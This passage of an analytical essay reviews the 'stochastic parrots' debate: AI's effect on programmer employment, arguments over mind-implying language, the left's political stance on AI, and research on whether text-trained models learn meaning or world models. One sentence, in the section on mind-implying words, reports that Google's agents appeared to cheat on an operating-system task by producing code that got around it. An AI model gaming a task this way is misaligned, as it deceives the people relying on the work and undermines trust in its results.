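| A survey of more than 1,000 executives | 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% because of AI already in use | Executives may misjudge or misreport their reasons |
| A survey of American hiring managers | 59% emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounded better than financial trouble | It covers explanations, not the causes of the cuts |
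| A study by Federal Reserve economists | Software engineers' employment kept growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI | It leaves out self-employment and relies on an estimate of what would have happened |
| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers | Agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases | Neither count measures how useful the software is |

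Several well-known layoffs seem to have had less to do with automation than the companies suggested. Block, a financial technology company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder said AI made smaller teams possible. But the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings.

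So far, Bender and Hanna have been right that AI would not cause mass layoffs, at least among programmers. But layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect, because a company that stops hiring beginners can shrink over a few years as people leave, without laying anyone off. The essay acknowledges that AI affects employment mainly by slowing hiring. If the 3-point gap lasted three years, there would be roughly 9% fewer of these jobs than without it. That would not be mass unemployment, but it would matter to someone looking for a first job, and an overall figure can hide larger losses among beginners.

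Narayanan and Kapoor explain the modest effect by comparing a programmer's work to a sandwich, with writing code as the middle layer between deciding what to build and checking and answering for the result. AI has compressed the middle layer, but it was never most of the job. One 2019 review found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, depending on the study. The explanation fits the gap between eight times the code and 30% more releases, although some of the extra code may be unnecessary.

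The essay also claims that the outer layers have resisted automation for reasons other than limits on the models' abilities. That is doubtful, because the same essay warns that AI is too unreliable for teams to release important code without testing and understanding it. Unreliability is a limit, and developers are working hard to remove it. The essay falls back on the argument that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. Society can do this, but the argument is only advice, and a competitive company might not follow it.

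Narayanan, whom many readers still associate with the phrase "snake oil", has since conceded much about the middle layer. Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects human jobs to consist of what is left, such as working out what needs doing next.

The second half of Bender and Hanna's prediction, that jobs will get worse, is harder to test. Simon Willison, a well-known developer, has said that supervising coding agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, wrote that the company "shoved AI down everyone's throats" for very limited productivity gains. She turned down a 75% raise and quit. These accounts are believable, but two people's experiences don't show that work has got worse in general, and other programmers may be glad to hand over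 the tedious parts.

The survey of executives gives the hype critics better support. Of those surveyed, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Many workers apparently lost their jobs because of what executives expected AI to do soon, and their former colleagues presumably had to absorb some of the work. Exaggerated claims about AI can therefore harm workers before the technology replaces anyone.

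### Words that imply a mind

Bender and Inie objected to the words most people use to discuss these systems, including words for thinking ("reasoning", "hallucinating"), words that present a system as the one acting ("ChatGPT helps the students"), and words for communication ("asked", "told", "lied"). They argued that all of these hide the people who build and use the software, and encourage readers to trust it too much. They suggested describing what someone uses a system to do, and replacing "good at", which implies skill, with "good for".

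The idea came from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who warned in 1976 against "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what they have to prove. They should call it G0034 and see whether they can persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

This is good advice, and it applies to a lot of marketing. But McDermott accepted that the programmer might succeed, a possibility that Bender and Inie's view of flawless performance excludes.

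Their proposed wording also works best when a system does what its user intended. Google's agents appeared to cheat in an early attempt at the operating system, though nobody was using them to cheat. An engineer can report this without mentioning minds, by saying that the program produced code that got around the task. But "good for" cannot describe behavior that served no user's purpose, and describing such behavior becomes more important as companies give agents longer tasks. Bender and Inie have a stronger argument about responsibility, because a company should not be able to excuse a false statement by saying that its chatbot "made a mistake".

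### Critics who disagree about whether it works

By 2026 the critics were also arguing with each other. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, accepted that the technology had improved. He noted that agents could write code, run it and rewrite it until it worked, and that several could check each other's output, which made them somewhat more reliable. He still thought the parrot description was right, and called a group of agents a "stochastic flock", but he told other critics to stop adding that AI "doesn't even work".

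Salvaggio's reason is strategic as well as factual. A system that doesn't work can't threaten anyone's job, and one that nobody uses can't do much damage to the environment. If the industry were really selling nothing of value, critics could wait for it to collapse. People who accuse the critics of misleading the public often have these dismissals in mind, and his argument shows why critics might want to abandon them too.

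Salvaggio replaced his earlier objections with ones that assume the software is useful. One is "slopware", software that people generate faster than anyone can review it. A budgeting program might work for the single man who made it but cause overdraft fees for a single mother who borrows it. A small town might generate a garbage collection scheduler that sends residents' requests to a file it deletes every night. These examples are invented but plausible, and such problems get worse as software becomes easier to make. Salvaggio overreaches when he says that hallucinations, the false statements a model generates, are mathematically impossible to eliminate and that models can therefore never be "truth machines". People can rely on an imperfect system, but to decide whether to use one, they need to know how often it is wrong and how easily someone can catch the errors.

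In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) criticized both people who use the parrot metaphor merely to deflate hype and people who revise their criticism whenever models improve. They wrote that the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They were concerned about what people lose when they hand over thinking to a statistical system, and about the displacement of work done mostly by women.

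Critics are right to ask what harm a system does, and a higher test score doesn't answer that question. But they also have to consider improvement, because the harm, and who bears it, depend partly on how well the system works. A secretary has to correct the letters if a model drafts them badly, but may lose the job if it drafts them well. Ray and Guest's own concern about displacement presupposes that systems are capable enough to replace people, or that employers believe they are. Bender and Hanna can more easily account for the second case, which the survey of executives suggests is common. Salvaggio's approach is more useful for the first, because it allows a critic to admit that the software works and still object to what a company is doing with it.

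## The charge that ethics scholars were blind to scale, and the replies

In February 2026, an argument among researchers about language models became political. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the political left of treating AI as "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore". He traced this attitude largely to Bender, whom he considered the person probably most responsible for the idea that a language model is just autocomplete. He found versions of that idea in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and thought it might have been defensible in 2023 but no longer was.

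Kagan-Kans complained that "the properties of scale" rarely came up in left-wing discussions of AI. He argued that predicting one word is fairly simple, but that repeating it trillions of times in training builds up a very complex web of associations. He compared the skeptics to people who point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how much heat the gas traps. Similarly, the fact that a model predicts the next word doesn't show how much it can do. The comparison rebuts a bad argument that models are weak without showing that they are strong. As evidence of their strength, Kagan-Kans pointed to reports of automated work, the AI companies' fast-growing revenue and the trillions of dollars invested. The investment is the weakest evidence of the three, since investors have often been wrong.

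He and others accuse the critics of four things: predicting failures that did not happen, refusing to revise their views, retreating to claims that no test could refute, and leaving the public and the left unprepared. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest.

The accusers do not all belong to the AI safety community. *Transformer* is close to it according to one opponent, who called it an effective altruist newsletter; many people in the effective altruist movement worry about AI catastrophe. But Kagan-Kans also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who doubts that AI seriously threatens civilization. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write. Gyges, by contrast, never mentions catastrophe and worries about surveillance, biased data and the power of large companies, concerns similar to those in the parrots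 paper. The Philosophical Salon called the belief that language models do not work "denialism" and traced it to the parrots paper and *The AI Con*. A left-wing writer concerned about human extinction had already complained, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, that the left "isn't seriously engaging with AI".

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Sam Bowman made an early and more careful version of the charge in October 2021, seven months after the parrots paper. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, he agreed that hype was real and harmful, but he also worried about "underclaiming", or implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are. He was criticizing his own field, natural language processing, not AI ethics.

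One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang automatically altered a reading test in ways that fooled computers but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on the same altered test, about half the error rate, but researchers kept citing the old result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analyzing pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone who reads such papers alongside announcements of new models is comparing the new models' successes with older models' failures.

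Bowman made a narrow complaint about the parrots paper. Part of the paper's evidence that models do not understand language came from tests whose makers had filtered out the examples that simpler systems got right. Bowman objected that this distorts the scores. In the extreme case, a system will score zero on a test built entirely from its own mistakes, however good it is. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody had designed the test to trick it.

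Bowman's main argument was that researchers who played down a system's abilities to discourage its use could lose credibility and easily achieve the opposite. Suppose a company finds that screening job applications with a language model saves time. If a researcher tells the managers that the model doesn't understand language, they will trust their own experience, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that the model is biased. Bowman also thought that nobody could prepare for more powerful systems without an honest account of current ones. Some of the dangers he had in mind were catastrophic, though he did not consider any of the arguments for them conclusive.

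The papers he collected show that underclaiming occurred, but he gave no example of a company dismissing a warning because of it. He had close ties to AI safety, and thanked Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Rohin Shah, who all worked on it, for discussions. But he also thanked Deb Raji, who later co-wrote the paper on AI products that don't work, and Anna Rogers, the linguist who had refused to test GPT-3 for free.

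### Whose predictions, and who changed their mind?

Gyges makes the accusation about failed predictions most bluntly, arguing that the parrot theory, insofar as anyone could ever test it, "has been falsified in every possible way". Checking this factual claim means finding out what each critic said a model could not do, when they said it, and which models they meant.

Kagan-Kans's clearest example of a failed forecast comes from *n+1*, which wrote in fall 2025 that the technology's improvement was already slowing and would stall. A few weeks later, companies released three models that he thinks made AI capable of changing daily life. The parrots paper had made no such prediction, so it should not be blamed for the magazine's forecast.

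The complaint that the critics never revised their views is mainly about Bender, who according to Kagan-Kans has shown "little sign of altering her view". Slides from her talks support his claim. At a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) said that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding" and had "almost no appropriate use cases". In slides from February 2026, Bender (2026) still summarized the octopus argument, with GPT-3 as the example of a system whose only input is form. Slides about a 2020 paper will naturally describe the systems of 2020, and what counts as an "appropriate" use depends partly on how much risk one accepts. Still, her argument hardly changed over a period when the models changed a great deal.

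Her co-authors and allies have moved in different directions. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell and colleagues argued on safety grounds in 2025 against building autonomous agents, and credited the models with abilities far beyond parroting. Gebru, writing with Émile Torres in 2024, attacked the goal of artificial general intelligence, but apparently not because she thought it was a con. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio said that, for agents, he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame." *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that reasoning models are no longer mere stochastic parrots, but agrees with the skeptics that even advanced models are not bound by the truth.

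Kagan-Kans noticed that the octopus paper makes its claim about meaning "in principle", so no improvement in performance could count against it. He regards the claim as closer to a definition than to a finding. If he is right, better models give Bender no reason to revise that claim, and she is not at fault for keeping it. They may still be evidence against what she expected models to do.

### Claims that no test could refute

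Gyges calls Bender and Koller's argument circular because their definition of meaning already places meaning outside the training data. Gyges grants that the conclusion follows from this definition but asks why anyone should accept it. Other theories hold that meaning lies at least partly in how people use words, and training text contains plenty of evidence of that use. Gyges also argues that if the argument covers only models trained purely on text prediction, it no longer applies to any leading system. If it covers today's chatbots, it leaves out the images, tests and human judgments that developers now train them on, some of which Bender and Koller accepted as possible sources of meaning.

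*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the phrase has survived because it was never one claim. It distinguishes seven claims and gives a verdict on each:

| What someone may mean by "stochastic parrot" | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|
| The model only knows which words tend to follow which | Dead, and was never true |
| Its abilities are brittle and will fail on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead |
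| Its internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| It cannot really update its beliefs after training | Dead |
| It has no real goals | Ill |
| Nobody can hold it accountable, so it cannot take part in giving reasons | Unkillable |
| It lacks some further ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul | Unkillable |

People who disagree about almost everything else can all call a model a stochastic parrot, and the post counts some safety researchers among them. If new evidence refutes one version of the claim, a critic can "shift to another without acknowledging the move", though the post says this may not be deliberate.

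Its list surprisingly omits grounding, the connection between words and things that the catapult and bear stories were about, as a reader pointed out in the comments. The same reader doubted that the parrots paper made the simple claim about which words follow which, because Bender and colleagues described large steps between older language models and Transformers.

The word "retreat" also implies that someone made a testable claim and later replaced it with an untestable one. Showing this requires two statements by the same person, because a loose group can seem to change its position when different members speak at different times, even if none of them has changed their mind. The timing weakens the charge against Bender, since the claim of principle dates from 2020, when she and Koller also made claims that tests could refute. If she now relies only on the claim of principle, she has dropped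 part of her original position, but she did not invent a new one to escape the evidence.

A claim that a model's performance cannot refute is not always an evasion. For example, whether society should accept a statement for which no person or company is accountable is a question about values. An excellent model could make people more willing to accept such statements, but it would not prove that they should.

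### Did the left leave the field to others?

Kagan-Kans thinks the left will be the first to suffer from the critics' influence. He argues that people who believe AI is fake will wait for the bubble to burst instead of regulating the technology or planning for it. He wanted the left to work on treaties to slow a race towards superintelligence, on a basic income if people need one, and on using AI to improve public services. He also cited an industry survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. That difference is real, but it is weak evidence of who understands AI better.

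Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that the researchers who expect the fastest progress have tended to leave universities for companies, which have the computing power. Kagan-Kans inferred that this has made universities too skeptical and industry too optimistic, and that the left listens only to the universities. He made an exception for politicians, especially Bernie Sanders, who had begun warning about AI. Sanders is also a poor example of Bender's influence, since Bender and Hanna called his interest in existential risk a "descent into doomerism".

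In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the journalist Brian Merchant denied that the left was missing anything. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, to state laws, and to campaigns against data centers. He attributed much of this to left-wing criticism of AI's effects on workers, artists and the environment, though he thought AI executives had helped by talking about automating everyone's jobs. He suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. Merchant does not think AI is useless. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he said there was little controversy about whether it can write code.

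Later events support his point about opposition. In a June poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The conservative magazine National Review blamed the left for the opposition in *How the Left Convinced Americans That AI Data Centers Are the Root*. But Steve Bannon, on the right, has also attacked AI as a threat to working people, so not all of the opposition comes from the left. A town can also block a data center without any view about what future models will do. Merchant and Kagan-Kans are measuring different things, and which of them counts as preparation depends on what one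 thinks people need to prepare for.

### Who benefits

Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the website Aftermath, answered Kagan-Kans the same week in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*. Jackson wrote that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they ask whether AI improves their lives and livelihoods. Jackson had once believed Silicon Valley's promise that machines would let people work less, but then watched companies such as Uber and Lyft make people work more. Critics who ask "who benefits from this?" are judging whose interests should count, which benchmarks don't measure, so they don't need to show that the software works badly.

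Jackson's own answer is that AI has improved life only for people who get rich from it. That factual claim is too sweeping, given how many people choose to use chatbots. Jackson also defended the view that Kagan-Kans was attacking, writing that next-word prediction is still "exactly as simple as it sounds" however often a computer repeats it, and that the resulting system cannot reason. This is again a claim about AI's abilities, and someone can reject it and still share Jackson's objection to exploitation.

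Bender's proposals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that her followers would just wait for AI to collapse. She told Gulan (2026) that, besides privacy and environmental rules, she wanted regulators to protect workers' right to organize and to limit the spread of synthetic text and images.

### Scholars and the people who repeat them

Another reply is that the scholars should not have to answer for every writer who borrows their slogan. Kagan-Kans took many of his examples from novelists, podcasters and social media. He accepted that Bender understands her philosophical position, and that people who "parrot the parrots hypothesis thirdhand" often do not. Five years after the paper, Bender (2026) made a similar point in the essay *Stochastic Parrots*, writing that "the phrase outran the paper" as people began using it as a name for language models.

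This defense works less well for Bender than for some of the other authors, because she has also written for a wide public and chose vivid terms for the models, such as "synthetic text extruding machine". How much responsibility a scholar bears when readers turn a vivid phrase into a cruder claim is partly a moral question. Whether the phrase led people to dismiss AI is a separate, factual question, and finding similar sentences in magazines does not settle it. A historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's article said that humanities scholars were mostly worried about students who use a chatbot before they have learned to write. The historian often heard colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but thought they said so to cope with that problem. If so, their dismissal came from their worries about students and not from anything Bender wrote.

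### Bracy's partial agreement

Catherine Bracy works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, although she agreed with Merchant that the left was doing better than its critics believed. She said anyone on the left who works on AI policy has to admit that the "fancy autocomplete" view is widespread. She attributed some of the left's progress to the industry's bad behavior, and complained that AI safety groups have more money and seem to save their harshest criticism for people like her.

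Bracy argued that the left's real failure was having policies but no story that moves people. In her view, the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, relationships and what makes a life human. At a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, she met religious leaders and a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot. She agreed with them about how to govern AI but had met almost none of them before. She argued that nobody can offer the public a vision of life with AI after conceding that the technology is unimportant.

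Bracy also thought that, at least politically, it "doesn't really matter" whether the skeptics are right about the technology, because AI is already reshaping society. Gyges takes nearly the opposite view, noting that China uses language models in minority languages to surveil ethnic minorities. Whether Americans should worry about their own government doing the same depends on whether such surveillance can work. Bracy is right that a union can bargain over today's software without settling what the next model will do. But her coalition's program assumes that AI will have profound effects on society and the economy, so she has already taken a position on how much the technology can do.

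## Whether models trained on text acquire meaning or a model of the world

In 2021 Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is grounded in an intention to communicate, in a model of the world or in a model of what the reader is thinking. "It can't have been," they added, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Bender quoted the passage in May 2026, in a post about misconceptions about her work.

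The reason they gave supports the claim about intent, but not the claim about the world. A weather forecasting program has never shared a thought with anyone, yet it contains a detailed model of the atmosphere. Programmers put that model there, so the example doesn't show whether language models form their own, but it does show that the two claims need separate arguments. A language model might form a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged, because that makes the next word easier to predict.

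### Two readings of the octopus

In 2020, the doctoral student Julian Michael responded at length to the octopus paper in *To Dissect an Octopus*. He found that people were arguing about two different claims, one about behavior and a broader one about what the octopus lacks.

On the behavioral reading, a system trained only on form will eventually reveal that it hasn't learned meaning. Koller accepted this reading during the conference discussion, writing that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" such a learner. Michael pointed out that passing any one test can't refute this claim. The test also requires only text, and it isn't obvious why a system trained on text could never work out how B would reply.

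Bender preferred the other reading, writing in the same discussion that the thought experiment was meant to show what was missing from the octopus's input, and that it didn't really matter when the octopus could fool A. On this reading, calling the result "understanding" is a category error, however well the octopus performs.

Michael also doubted that the failures Bender and Koller cited supported their argument. When Allyson Ettinger asked BERT to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". But BERT was trained to predict likely text, which is often untrue. Writers mention flying pigs more readily than walking ones, for example. A model trained this way could therefore contain the right information and still produce a false sentence.

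Both readings involve the claim that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses. Michael inferred from it that Bender and Koller would not count any amount of recall as understanding, and that they cared about generalizing correctly to new cases. But then how far a text predictor generalizes is a question for experiment, and Bender and Koller had assumed the answer when they made the claim about memorizing. Michael did think the octopus might generalize badly in one respect. It only listens, so it may never learn what causes what, and its replies could go wrong when a rare event such as a bear attack becomes common.

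In Michael's best example, the octopus has learned from conversation alone where every color word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, and vivid and washed out, without knowing what any of those six terms refers to. It then swims ashore, and A shows it what they mean. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael asked when it had learned the word, and the only answer he could accept was "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender agreed that a small "toe hold" combined with the patterns in language could in principle take a learner a long way. That leaves the narrower thesis that some part of meaning has to come from outside the text, though Michael suspected that this part might be small.

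He thought the critics were right to object to the word "understanding", and wrote that there was no reason to believe language models contained recognizable concepts of truth or belief.

### Meaning from other words

Other writers rejected the definition itself. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. "Justice" refers to no object anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing that could exist, but people understand both. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a barcode. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter, which then gets delivered. A system that has learned those connections from text has learned part of what "postage stamp"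 means.

They cited experiments in which models trained on text had learned much of how colors relate to one another, such as which are close to which. In another experiment they cited, a model needed only a few examples tying words to actual colors or directions to match the remaining words correctly, much as Michael's octopus does on the beach. They conceded that the octopus lacks some of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like.

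The account does not easily explain how words at the edge of the network connect to things that aren't words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some link to perception and action, such as pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill's criticism of Bender and Koller was also mostly misdirected. They accused Bender and Koller of assuming that meaning is reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, but Bender and Koller had defined meaning in terms of communicative intent.

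Piantadosi and Hill addressed intent separately, arguing that a model's internal states cause its words, and that if those states have conceptual roles, the words in one sense express a meaning the model represented first. They also thought large models probably do some implicit planning before they produce a sentence. This was mostly a guess in 2022, but researchers later found a case of such planning.

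### Reference without experience

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagined Luke, who reads a one-sentence article stating that the mathematician Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and texts this to a friend. In fact, Gödel proved it. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

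On this account, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that a word's reference is fixed by something outside the speaker's head. It explains how someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen argued that describing it as bare form is a mistake. They didn't claim to have proved that models' words refer, which in their view depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community.

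*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that exposure to a word is not enough to borrow it, because on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account the borrower must also intend to use the name for whatever the others use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and replied that the intention can be very slight, since small children refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. They left open whether a model could have even so slight an intention.

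Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that the octopus's word "bear" refers to bears, A is no better off, because the octopus can refer to bears without having any idea what to do about one. Under externalism, language models can refer to things without understanding them. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledged in a footnote that Bender and Koller had asked a different question, which was whether a model could learn the relation between words and meanings.

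This argument remains unresolved. A few months after the parrots paper, Christopher Potts and five co-authors wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that doubts about what future models could understand "may be premature", though they knew of no proof that such models would succeed. About half of the natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey led by Michael agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

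### What can be proved

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues formalized the Java case mathematically. Their hypothetical learner gets far more help than real text would provide. It can ask whether any two expressions in a language, such as "2+6" and "8", have the same value in a given context, which is an idealized unit test. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which ones are equal.

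If each expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always succeed. For "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to "2+6", then records that string's position. Every other expression with the value eight gets the same number. This captures which expressions share a meaning, but the number doesn't connect them to anything outside the language.

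In real programming languages, a name like x can stand for 3 in one program and 7 in the next. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages with this property that differ only in a hidden limit, which can be any whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages check whether a number is below the limit. A learner can confirm that 5 is below it, then 1,000, then a billion, but can't tell from any finite series of questions whether the limit is infinite or just larger than every number tried so far. So no learning procedure works for the whole family.

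The proof is sound, but it sets a very strict standard. A learner that answered correctly for every number up to a trillion would still fail, as would a person limited to asking the same questions. Merrill and colleagues made no strong claim about natural language, though they expected it to be harder than code. Their result shows that text does not always determine meaning completely, which is a much weaker claim than that text provides little information about meaning.

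Emily Cheng and Ryan Cotterell, in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, came closer to what Bender and Koller had meant, because they asked how well a listener can recover a speaker's intent. Let M now be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes both the surroundings and the earlier conversation. H measures uncertainty in bits. Then:

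H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is how uncertain a listener remains after hearing the words alone. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener also knows the context, which is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second is what the context adds. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of guessing the right one from the words alone obeys:

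p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

Here H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Suppose "It's cold in here" leaves five equally likely intents: close the window, turn up the heating, lend me a coat, let's leave, or nothing in particular. Then H(M | U) is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and the inequality holds only if p is exactly 0.2. No amount of training data can raise p, because the missing information isn't in the sentence, but seeing that the window is open might raise it a great deal.

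This is solid support for the critics on intent, but the limit applies to people as well. Someone who finds the sentence on a scrap of paper has at best a one-in-five chance of identifying what the speaker meant. A chatbot usually has the earlier conversation, which Cheng and Cotterell count as context, so it often has more information than the sentence alone. The limit also concerns what one speaker meant on one occasion, so a model could reach it constantly and still have learned from text how cold, windows and coats are related.

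### Translation without paired texts

Bender and Koller had named one result that would seem to count against them: accurate translation by a system that had never seen a translated sentence. Such translation relies on the same patterns that the octopus uses. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words from similar contexts. If each list is treated as a point, the words of a language form a cloud. French speakers write about cats, milk and mice in much the same combinations as English speakers do, so the two clouds have roughly the same shape, and the program can rotate one until it fits over the other. The French point nearest "cat" will then probably be "chat". Piantadosi and Hill noted that this works without any prior knowledge of which words match.

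To go from translating words to translating sentences, the system roughly translates a French sentence into English and then trains itself to recover the original French from that translation. In 2017 Guillaume Lample and colleagues scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, for short image captions in English and French. On news text they scored only 15.1, well below ordinary systems.

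GPT-3 did much better, though none of its training was designed for translation. Brown and colleagues reported that in few-shot tests it scored 39.2 points from French into English, compared with 35.0 for the best system they cited that was trained on paired texts. From English into French it scored 32.6, compared with 45.6 for the best such system. About 93% of the words in its training data were English, which probably explains why it did better when translating into English.

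This is not quite the test Bender and Koller described, because the web is full of translations. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and found more than 30 million translated pairs in at least 44 languages. Removing such pairs made models translate noticeably worse, though the effect was smaller in larger models. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-3's ability to translate came from translated pairs and how much from unpaired text.

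Bender and Koller's reply, that accurate translation would then not require understanding, is reasonable on the definitional reading, since matching French words to English ones connects neither language to anything else. But it concedes a lot about what a system trained on text can do. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that machines could never translate well. A translator has to realize that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a child's playpen. If a system gets such sentences right from text alone, then text has supplied that information about the world, whatever we call it.

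Michael recalled a similar moment from 2015. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped devise a test of common sense based on ambiguous pronouns, what she would conclude if a statistical system passed it. She said it would mean the test wasn't what its designers had thought. She was partly right, because researchers later found unintended clues in the questions. But Michael warned that no evidence could change the mind of someone who gives this answer every time. Examining how a system got its answer avoids this problem.

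### Looking inside a model

The clearest experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the discs they trap. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict the next move in 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". They did not give the model the board, the rules, or the information that two players were involved.

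After training, only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves, compared with 93% before. Li and colleagues then removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all games, and tested the model on those games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorized games. This is a very small example of the kind of generalization that the argument about infinite memorizing had left out.

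They then trained a probe, a second small network that uses the numbers inside the first one as it processes a game to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on a model with random parameters.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing that information changed the model's predictions. They altered the internal numbers until the probe indicated a different board, such as one with a disc flipped from white to black, and left the list of moves unchanged. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when they left the numbers alone and scored its predictions against the altered board. The method even worked for boards that no legal game could produce.

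A system trained only to predict Othello moves therefore built a representation of the board and used it. Small as it is, the board arguably counts as a world, because Bender and Koller had allowed intents to be about invented worlds and computer file systems. As a statement of principle, "it can't have been" is wrong about world models. The result doesn't settle whether language models have intent, and modeling the world from English is much harder, because English text doesn't determine the state of the world as a list of moves determines a board.

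Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in ordinary language models in 2023. They gave Llama 2, a family of models trained on text, the names of about 40,000 places and fitted a linear formula to predict each place's location from the models' internal numbers. In the largest model, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When they fitted it without any places from certain countries, it placed those countries' cities roughly correctly relative to each other but often in the wrong part of the map. The researchers mostly read the coordinates without altering them, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses them. But Llama 2 before post-training is a pure language model in the critics' sense, and it had formed something like a map.

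*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, traced longer chains of processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognizable thing. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it produced "Sacramento".

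The researchers also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Piantadosi and Hill had guessed at this kind of planning. The planning is hard to describe as stitching sequences together haphazardly, because the planned last word shaped the words before it. It doesn't prove communicative intent, which also requires an aim directed at a reader. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the cases that worked.

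### Maps with impossible streets

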